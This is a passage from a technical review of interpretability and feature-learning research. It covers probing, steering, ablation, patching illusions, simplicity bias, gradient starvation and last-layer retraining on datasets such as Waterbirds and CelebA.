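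The model reads its answer from a separate position called the classification token, which collects information from the image patches. Probes recover the count from this token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token's activation with one from another image changes the answer only when done in the final layers.

The most likely reason is that later layers are still adding information to the middle-layer token. After the researchers replace its activation, these layers add information from the object patches, which still reflect the old image. This information outweighs the new count in the token, though the new count can still reach the output. The count in the object patches becomes readable too late to reach the classification token. The paper offers a similar explanation and calls it preliminary. The evidence comes from 20 pairs of images and one trained network.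 The probes were also linear, so the middle-layer patches could hold a more precise count in a form that such probes cannot read.

### Readable early in training, hard to steer

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked readability and steering in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The models were tested on four families of tasks, such as overriding a learned expectation or ignoring a distracting cue. For each model, checkpoint and task family, Xun trained a probe to read the target variable from an inner layer and measured how well the model's answer score (the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit) predicted the same variable. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation and compared the change in the answer score with the changes from random directions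 of the same length.

Probes reached an AUC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers became informative much later. In the largest model, the AUC of the answer score rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. Steering hardly worked at any stage. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, its effect stayed within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Of the five exceptions, four were negative effects in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48 comparisons.

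Xun concludes that the variable is represented more and more strongly but "increasingly ignored by the readout". The measurements support the first claim better than the second. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. Xun divides the effect of the fixed push by this size and gets about 0.1%. But this ratio falls whenever the activation grows, even if the readout's response per unit of activation stays the same. If the response is linear, the activation's influence is the effect per unit multiplied by its size, so a larger activation with the same response per unit would have more influence.

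The experiment also cannot distinguish a small steering effect from none, though it rules out a large one in these models. The largest effect in any combination was 0.016, while random directions typically changed the score by 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and by 0.033 in the largest model. Finding no clear steering effect also does not show that the models would do equally well without the information, which only erasure could test. Xun repeated the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2 and found the same order of events with smaller effects, which counted as a weak replication under rules fixed in advance.

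Other work on Pythia suggests that the result depends on the task and the choice of direction. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's name-and-item task, probes on the two smallest models ended training at or below chance accuracy. Xun's target variables were nearly perfectly readable after less than 1% of training. They may lie close to the surface of the prompt, and the study has no untrained network for comparison. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times from the 160-million-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Across several model families, steering worked best for concepts that the logit lens could already recover at an inner layer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. A probe trained on labels may find a direction that separates the labels well but has little weight in the readout.

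Some probe directions do affect a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) erased a direction for the truth of statements at layer 20 of a language model, and the model's behaviour flipped on 18.1% of the statements. By contrast, *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable signal in Google's model Gemma for whether a gain or loss had been realised, but pushing along its direction did not reliably change the model's risky choices. Pushing the opposite way did not reverse them either, so a stronger push would probably not have helped.

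### Why an intervention may have no effect

If a model's behaviour does not change after information is removed, the removal may have failed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an attempt to erase one bit of information from a language model. At layer 24, probes still scored between 0.91 and 1.00 after the erasure. At layer 32, their scores fell to about 0.6, but not reliably enough to meet the standard set beforehand. The model's behaviour did not change, but because the erasure did not meet that standard, the paper draws no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

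Later layers can also undo a removal that succeeded at an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about the twelve part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no input words masked, probes on the following layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. INLP, the removal method they used, removes only what linear classifiers can detect, so later layers can turn the remaining traces into a form that linear classifiers can detect again.

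Removing one of several redundant copies of information can also have little effect, even when the network uses that information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a single unit that separates function words from content words changed a model's predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. Training had distributed the distinction over many units, so the appropriate test is to erase the direction they share. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a similar problem in image networks. Ablating units one at a time suggested that selective units were no more important than others, while ablating many together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

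Later layers may also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The researchers measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is the amount the layer's output adds when it goes straight to the readout. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researchers replace that output with one from another prompt and let the later layers respond.

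In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and the MLP layers that alternate with them process each position separately. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 add more to the logit. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that adds 10 to a logit may lower the logit by only 3.

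A small ablation effect is poor evidence that a layer is unimportant, unless the layer's direct effect is also small. McGrath and colleagues do not know why networks compensate for ablated layers. Their model was trained without dropout, the cause that earlier researchers had suggested. The compensation is usually incomplete, so a sufficiently sensitive experiment should still detect some effect from ablating an important component.

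### Why a patch may work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction can change an answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. The first number has zero weight in everything that follows. The second could change the answer but is 0 for both inputs.

A researcher now patches from A into B along the diagonal direction *w* = (1, 1)/√2. The two inputs differ by √2 along *w*, so the patched activation is

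(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The answer changes because the second number is now 1, a value neither input produces on its own. The first number, which holds the difference between A and B, has no effect on the answer, so the result wrongly suggests that the network reads this difference along *w*. Replacing the whole activation exposes the mistake, because B then receives (1, 0), the second number stays at 0, and the answer does not change.

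Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, on a task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Patching one direction in an MLP layer changed the answer as if that direction encoded the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are prone to this because a matrix maps their many inner units to a smaller number of outputs, so many directions among the inner units have no effect on the outputs. They also found a direction in the running sum to which all layers add their results that does represent the positions, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

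Alternatively, the layer might contain two directions that both carry the information and whose effects normally cancel, so that patching one of them stops the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their results would then imply such pairs in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. Zhengxuan Wu and others, who had worked on methods for finding such directions, replied that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most researchers would accept. Under either description, successfully patching a single direction does not show that the layer normally affects the answer.

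### When information counts as unused

Researchers need several results together to call information unused. A probe must recover the information from inputs it has not seen, and do better than on a suitable control. After the information is removed, newly trained probes must fail to recover it at that layer and at later ones. These probes should be flexible enough to detect any form of the information that the rest of the network could use. The removal must leave the network's output probabilities unchanged, as well as its answers. Removing a property that the network does use, by the same procedure, must change the output, since otherwise the experiment may be too insensitive to detect use. Later layers must also be unlikely to have compensated for the removal, either because no later layers remain or because the component's direct effect on the output is small too. Patching can add independent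 evidence. If the network does not use the information, replacing the entire activation with one from an input where only that information differs should not change the answer.

The phrase boundaries in BERT come closest to meeting this standard. INLP erased them until linear probes could no longer detect them, yet the probabilities of the predicted words barely changed. Erasing parts of speech the same way had a clear effect. Elazar and colleagues treat everything after the last layer as a linear readout, so linear probes are an adequate substitute for it, and no later layer could compensate for the erasure. The conclusion covers only the last layer and words visible in the input. It does not mean that BERT would do better by using the boundaries, because its input already contained the word it had to predict, so it had little to gain from them.

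## Training experiments with planted features

Probing and patching a finished network can show what it relies on but seldom why, because nobody knows exactly which properties predicted the label in its training data. Some researchers therefore build the data themselves, planting two or more features in every input and deciding how often each one agrees with the label. They train a network from scratch on this data, then use probes to measure which features it represents. To measure which features it relies on, they test it on inputs where one feature still agrees with the label and another varies at random.

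### Shapes, textures and colours

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used two sets of images. In the Navon images, a large letter (the shape) consists of small copies of another letter (the texture). Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, to name one of these properties while the others varied independently of it. Before and after training, they used linear probes on the upper layers to test whether each property could be recovered.

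Networks with random weights already preserved much of the information about the planted features. On Navon images, probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet classified shape and texture with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Probes on an untrained ResNet-50 reached about 25%. On Trifeature images, probes recovered colour perfectly from both untrained networks, shape less well and texture least.

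Training raised probe accuracy for the property the network had to name, unless accuracy was already perfect. It lowered accuracy for the other properties, though not to chance. A network trained on shape therefore still held some information about texture, but less than an untrained network with random weights. Ravichander and colleagues saw hardly any such loss when tense was irrelevant to a sentence encoder's task, but they compared two trained networks without an untrained baseline.

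In a further experiment, each of two properties determined the label, so the network could have used either. Hermann and Lampinen trained the probes on images in which the properties were independent, so a probe for shape could not succeed by using colour. When the properties were shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training. Shape was much less decodable, and in two of the three AlexNet layers it was less decodable than before training. When the properties were shape and texture, shape was more decodable, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In both pairs, the same property was more decodable in ResNet-50, and it was also the more decodable one in the untrained networks.

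When one property determined the label and another matched it some of the time, the second property was usually no more decodable than in the untrained network, and often less. This drop in decodability stayed roughly constant as the agreement rose, until at 90% agreement the second property became slightly more decodable than before training.

### An easy rule against a better one

In these image experiments, neglecting a feature did not lower the network's training accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen also built a task in which neglecting a feature would lower accuracy. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the list contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can compute. The other half contained a hard feature, whether two particular entries differ (XOR), which no weighted sum can compute. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy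 feature agreed with the label, from 50% to 100%, and trained small networks on 256 examples.

When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the best policy was to follow the hard feature whenever the two disagreed, which gave 90% accuracy. The networks still relied more on the easy feature. They relied mainly on the hard one only when the easy one was considerably less accurate.

Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well from the last hidden layer even when it predicted nothing, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Non-linear probes, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better, so the hard feature was not simply present in a form that a linear probe would miss. When the network was not using the hard feature, it kept noisy information about the inputs but did not compute the feature from them. Probes could still decode single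 inputs from either half with about 80% accuracy, but comparing two bits recovered at that accuracy, with independent errors, gives the right answer only 68% of the time.

The order in which the network learned the features may explain this. In a run where the easy feature agreed with the label only 65% of the time, probes could read that feature from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, while probes for the hard feature were at chance. The network learned the easy feature first. As it learned the hard one, its reliance on the easy feature declined, as did probe accuracy for that feature, but neither fell to chance.

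Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks to report both features through separate outputs. They compared these networks with others using representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently a network responds to each pair of inputs and then correlates these differences across two networks. The two-output networks closely resembled those trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature, so this comparison could easily miss that the two-output networks also computed XOR.

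### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme pattern. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce networks that compute simple functions. Researchers had often cited it to explain why large networks do well on new data. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. If all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones have values below, one piece is enough. In a "five-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

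One dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of these 50 features was enough to determine the label. Another dataset stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10, always pairing the digit 0 with a car and the digit 1 with a truck.

To test reliance, they replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples, which breaks its connection with the label and leaves the rest of the input alone. They scored the result by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC). This differs from the ranking AUC used for probes, but with two equally common classes it also gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Randomising the linear feature lowered the AUC to 0.5. Randomising all the complex features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the logits. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Four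 standard image networks likewise classified images by the digit and did not respond to the vehicle, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The bias persisted even when it made the networks less accurate on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-slab features that predicted the label perfectly. Six networks of different sizes reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data, and randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. After the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the seven-slab features from the same number of examples and reached 100%. An extensive search over training settings did not change the outcome. On the other datasets, neither using ensembles of networks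 nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made the models respond to the complex features.

### Suppressed, or kept but ignored

Shah and colleagues tested outputs and did not train probes. If a network's answer never depends on the vehicle, the network may have lost the information about it, or may still hold it in a layer that the readout gives no weight to. The randomisation test gives the same result in both cases.

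The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on composite digits ignored the harder digit but kept information about it, since a new last layer could still identify it. The XOR feature was missing from the last hidden layer whenever the network relied on the easy rule. In the networks that classified by colour, training reduced the information about shape without erasing it. A new last layer can recover a feature that the network has kept, but recovering one that training has suppressed or never built requires changing the earlier layers too.

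Probes on Shah and colleagues' networks would therefore have added a good deal of information. Shah and colleagues did prove, for a simplified dataset and a network with one hidden layer, that training barely moves the weights on the complex feature from their random starting values. That network learns to compute nothing from the complex feature, though its random weights may still pass on some information about it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the digits and vehicles again and reports a method for finding networks that respond to the vehicle. The invariance thus comes from the usual way of training such networks, not from a limit on what they can represent.

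### Gradient starvation in a two-feature model

A model with two weights is enough to show why an easy feature can hold back a harder one. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The easy feature has the value 3*y* and the hard feature the value *y*, so both identify the label but the easy one is three times as strong. The model's score is the sum of the two features multiplied by their weights *u* and *v*, and a positive score means +1. The margin, which is the score in favour of the correct answer, is

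m = 3u + v

The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer is

ε = 1 / (1 + e^m)

Gradient descent again changes each weight at a rate equal to the remaining error times the feature, so *u* grows at the rate 3ε and *v* at the rate ε. The margin therefore grows at the rate 10ε, and nine tenths of that growth comes from the easy feature. Once the easy feature has made ε small, the hard feature's weight almost stops growing.

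If the weights start at zero and the steps are small, the margin *m* after training time *t* (the number of steps times the step size) satisfies m + e^m = 1 + 10t. Without the easy feature, the margin *v* satisfies v + e^v = 1 + t. Solving both equations gives the following results.

| Training time | Error, both features | Hard feature's weight, both features | Error, hard feature alone | Hard feature's weight, alone |
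|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 4.57 |

At the start of training, the gradient on the hard feature's weight is the same with or without the easy feature. By time 100, the weight is less than a sixth of what it would have been without the easy feature. If the easy feature points to the wrong answer on a test input, the margin is −9*v* + *v* = −8*v*, because *u* is always three times *v*. The model therefore gets that input wrong however long it has trained, and at time 100 it gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.6%.

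Weight decay does not solve the problem. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, the hard feature's weight settles at 1.63 when it is alone and at 0.34 when the easy feature is present. *Gradient Starvation* proves this kind of reduction for its linear model. Here the hard feature is an input, so it stays available even with a small weight, but a deep network may never learn to compute it.

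An easy feature can also be strong because a network copies it. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that simple features are repeated many times in the last hidden layer, which makes the readout rely on them too much. In the two-feature model, nine copies of the easy feature, each only as strong as the hard one, would produce the same table. On this account, part of the bias comes from the readout, even when the hard feature is available to it.

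*Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. This can help when some examples are easier than others, but it would not help the two-feature model, where both features agree on every example and their weights would keep the same ratio. The paper tests the method on separating handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. The colour usually agrees with the label in training and usually disagrees in the test. Label noise limits any classifier that relies on the digits' shapes to about 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images.

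The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. On blank coloured images, both it and the ordinary network based their predictions on the colour and were right only 9.4% of the time. But it made these predictions with less confidence than the ordinary network, which was almost 100% confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, a variant of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The digit result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the training settings with access to the test conditions.

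### Computed equally well, represented unequally

Imbalance between features can arise even when they don't compete to predict the same label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave each feature its own output, so the network had to compute all of them. In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly.

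The researchers measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature by the share of variance it explains:

R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where *h* is the activation, *h̄* its average over all inputs, *ĥ* the best linear prediction of *h* from the feature's value, and E an average over test inputs. The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. Its share went on growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature.

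Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Another part arose because a network can encode a hard feature through many different combinations of the inputs. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

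The network used the hard feature even though it represented it weakly. Adding the average difference between activations with and without the hard feature flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller push than flipping the easy feature did. But when the researchers kept only the two directions along which activations varied most, the network reported the easy feature perfectly and the hard one at chance. It needed at least four directions to report the hard feature better than chance. A researcher who plots only the main directions of variation could therefore overlook a computation that the network performs without error.

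The imbalance also affects later readouts of the layer. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. The two-feature model may explain this, since the same error produces a larger weight update for a feature that varies more in the activation. A new readout can therefore reproduce the bias even when both features are fully available, if the easy feature is enough to predict most of the labels in the new training data.

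### When more data changes the feature

In the two-feature model, more training doesn't dislodge the shortcut. More data can do so if the shortcut makes mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description first has to specify a predictor *p*, which takes L(p) bits, and then to correct its uncertainty about each label. For *N* examples the expected cost is

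J(p) = L(p) + N · E[−log₂ p(y | x)]

A shortcut has a small fixed cost but may leave more uncertainty per label. If ℓ is a predictor's average cost per label, the complex predictor becomes cheaper when

N > (L_complex − L_shortcut) / (ℓ_shortcut − ℓ_complex)

For example, if colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, a predictor that uses colour alone needs at least 0.81 bits per label, while one that recognises the digits perfectly needs none. If the digit predictor takes 8,100 more bits to describe than the colour predictor, it becomes the better choice at 10,000 examples.

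To estimate a feature's complexity, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative. They added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had fully learned the feature, so by this measure a simple feature is one that takes few examples to learn. They then predicted the switching point and compared it with the one observed in networks trained on coloured digits that contained all the features. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts fairly well how two features will compete when they occur together, but it does not predict from first principles which features will be simple for a network to learn. Researchers have to measure that from the learning curves of similar networks.

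Real networks changed over gradually, with a range of dataset sizes at which they used both features, whereas the theory has a sudden switch.

More data can also make a network less robust. In a second experiment, the digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. The relation between colour and label reversed between two equally common environments, so colour alone did not predict the label. A pattern of dots at the edge of the image identified the environment, but to use it the network had to memorise 50 patterns for each environment. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes. With large datasets they relied on the combination of colour and pattern, which predicts the label better than the digit does in training but fails in a new environment.

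This account fits the earlier results. In Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles, the digit leaves no uncertainty about the label, so using the vehicle as well adds complexity without improving predictions, however much data there is. Their noisy linear feature leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty per label on average, so removing that uncertainty justifies one extra bit of complexity for every ten examples. A training set large enough to learn the complex features on their own may still be too small to justify adding them to the linear one. The networks trained with the noisy feature also reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on their training data, above the 95% that the feature allows. They must have memorised many of the exceptions, which would have removed most of the error that could have led them to learn the better features.

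### What synthetic data cannot show

Experiments with planted features show that a training objective can leave a useful feature unused or unlearned. They also show which conditions make this more likely, but not how often it happens with natural data. The researcher decides how far the features differ in difficulty and how reliably each predicts the label, and extreme choices can exaggerate the result. Natural features, such as a bird's outline, plumage and surroundings, also overlap in a picture instead of occupying separate halves. Each may be only partly predictive, a case that Marty and colleagues leave to future work.

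A ranking of features found in one network also may not hold in another. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape at once. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets, whose layers add their results to a running sum, represented shape most strongly. Both types learned colour fastest. When each image contained three objects and each question had two possible answers, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Most of these networks were small. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had applied measures of simplicity bias mainly to simple models and low-dimensional inputs. It also finds that the best strength of the bias differs between tasks.

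*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on the waterbird pictures and on Imagenette, another set of photographs, depended on only a few directions of their input. This fits simplicity bias in natural data, but a few directions can combine several features, and the finding does not show whether the models had lost the remaining features or had given them no weight. Most of the planted-feature experiments trained networks from random weights, whereas the bird classifier started with features from ImageNet, which are much easier to use than features it would have to build.

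## Retraining only the last layer

Researchers can replace a network's last layer to find out whether the network lost a feature or merely gave it too little weight. They freeze every earlier layer and fit a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the misleading feature does not predict the label. The frozen layers compute what they did before, so any gain must come from information that their output already contained in a form that a weighted sum can use. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting.

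The new readout is a linear probe for the label, and it replaces the original classifier. To fit it, Kirichenko and colleagues sort held-out examples into groups by label and misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land. They keep all of the smallest group and draw the same number of examples from each other group. Because this leaves few examples relative to the number of values in the activation, they add a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights.

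The balanced examples also add new labels, which alone might teach the network the task. To check this on the bird pictures, a dataset called Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all layers from scratch on the same examples. Worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. There were enough examples to reweight the features the network had already learned, but far too few to learn those features from scratch.

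### Why training prefers the wrong weights

Suppose that two features reach the readout of a bird classifier, each with the value +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The background matches the label in 95% of training images and the decoded bird feature in 90%. The two classes are equally common, and for a given label the two features make their mistakes independently. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, show that for a single feature that is right with probability *p*, the weight that minimises the cross-entropy loss is

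w = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the features' errors are independent, the same formula gives the best weight for each feature. The background gets ln 19 = 2.94 and the bird gets ln 9 = 2.20. The table shows the resulting score in favour of the correct answer, before and after refitting the readout on balanced data.

| Background | Bird feature | Share of training images | Score, original readout | Score, refitted readout |
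|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 9.5% | 0.7 | −2.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.5% | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | −5.1 | −2.2 |

In the original readout, the background outweighs the bird whenever the two disagree, so accuracy is 95% overall but 0% on images with a misleading background. In balanced data, the background matches the label half the time, so refitting sets its weight to ln 1 = 0 and leaves the bird's weight at 2.20. Accuracy is then 90% whatever the background. On the training images, however, refitting lowers overall accuracy from 95% to 90% and raises the average loss from 0.12 to 0.33. The refitted readout is therefore worse by the training objective, so training did not favor it.

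The bird feature was useful during training because it lowered the loss, even though it did not change any answers. A readout that uses only the background has an average loss of 0.20, and adding the bird feature lowers this to 0.12. Because the background sometimes predicts the wrong label, there is still some error for the bird feature to reduce, which limits gradient starvation.

### Waterbirds with and without their backgrounds

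Real networks receive evidence of varying strength, so a clear bird can outweigh a faint background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same pretrained ResNet-50 separately on four versions of Waterbirds, then tested each resulting network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
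|---|---|---|
| Background matches label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On images without a background, the networks in the second and third rows recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Even the network whose training data included no birds against the wrong background scored 94%.

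The network in the last row could not have learned any correlation between background and bird, yet it did hardly better on ordinary pictures than the network trained at 95%. Training on grey backgrounds does not teach the readout to ignore background features. Part of the poor accuracy in the second row may therefore come from backgrounds disturbing the classifier in ways unrelated to the correlation.

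Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the networks had to name the background and the bird was the misleading feature. When bird and background matched in 95% of training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary pictures and 93.1% with the bird removed. Since the bird could also mislead the networks, the failure does not depend on backgrounds being easier to learn than birds.

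### Dominoes and a few exceptions

Networks trained on Waterbirds start from ImageNet features, so it is hard to tell what training on the birds contributed. To test networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used Dominoes, the family of composite images that includes Shah and colleagues' digits and vehicles. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version of the dataset.

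When the top digit agreed with the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. When it agreed in 99% or 95% of them, the networks also learned the harder feature, the bottom half of the image. A new last layer could identify it almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

With perfect agreement, the new readout still did well on the 7s and 9s and on the clothes, but not on the vehicles. Networks trained only on the top digit, then given a new readout for the bottom half, scored 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. The networks trained on the full composites scored about the same. Their success with clothes is therefore no evidence that they had learned anything about clothes, since features for telling a 0 from a 1 give the same result. Training on the composites clearly helped only with the 7s and 9s.

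In an experiment with coloured digits, refitting the last layer also gave better results when some training images broke the link between colour and label. When colour matched the label in 95% of training images, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. When colour matched the label in every image, accuracy rose from 0% to 77.3%.

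### Gains and costs on standard tests

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared the method with others on four standard datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to identify whether the person is blond. Only 1% of the training pictures show blond men, so gender is a misleading feature. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference, and pairs with words such as "never" tend to be contradictions. The task in CivilComments is to identify whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity in the data is correlated with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. The two text tasks use BERT, which is far smaller than current language models.

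The table includes group DRO, which trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, new readout | Worst group, group DRO | Average, original | Average, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
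| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A new readout roughly matched group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where it scored three points lower. Average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, fell on every dataset, as in the worked example.

The original readout also depended much more on the details of training than the features did. Across eight training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% with the original readout, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% with a new one.

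Refitting on balanced examples from the original training set worked less well than refitting on held-out examples, reaching 58.0% on CivilComments compared with 70.1%. This is likely because the network had fitted its training examples so closely that their activations were no longer representative of those from new examples.

Retraining the last layer was much less effective at reducing reliance on texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, and a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced. This raised the share of shape-based classifications to 34.0% but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on those images raised the share to 81.4%, so most of the preference for texture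 seems to lie in the earlier layers.

### What determines the quality of the features

If the readout causes most of the failure, methods such as group DRO should work mainly by improving it. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this on six datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. With refitted readouts, the same networks scored 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. No robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any dataset after refitting.

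Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks either, so their readouts were already close to the best available. It did help on a set of satellite images, where the researchers fitted the new readout on images from later years than the training data.

The choice of network and pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and a set of chest X-rays. Across networks, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly linearly with ordinary accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays. ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network with extensive pretraining, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. On the X-rays, refitting often helped little, apparently because the original readouts already weighted the features well.

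A training choice such as weight decay can affect the readout and the features differently. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards. Weight decay had reduced the readout's reliance on gender without improving the features for hair colour.

Strong pretraining also makes Waterbirds less useful for testing feature learning. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 94.0% with a new readout before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the same kinds of bird. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On the other three image datasets, training improved the features of every network.

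Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar difference when they left out pretraining. On Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, a new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On the much larger CelebA, it raised accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. Ordinary training can therefore produce good features for a neglected group without ImageNet pretraining, but it needs enough data.

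### New kinds of images

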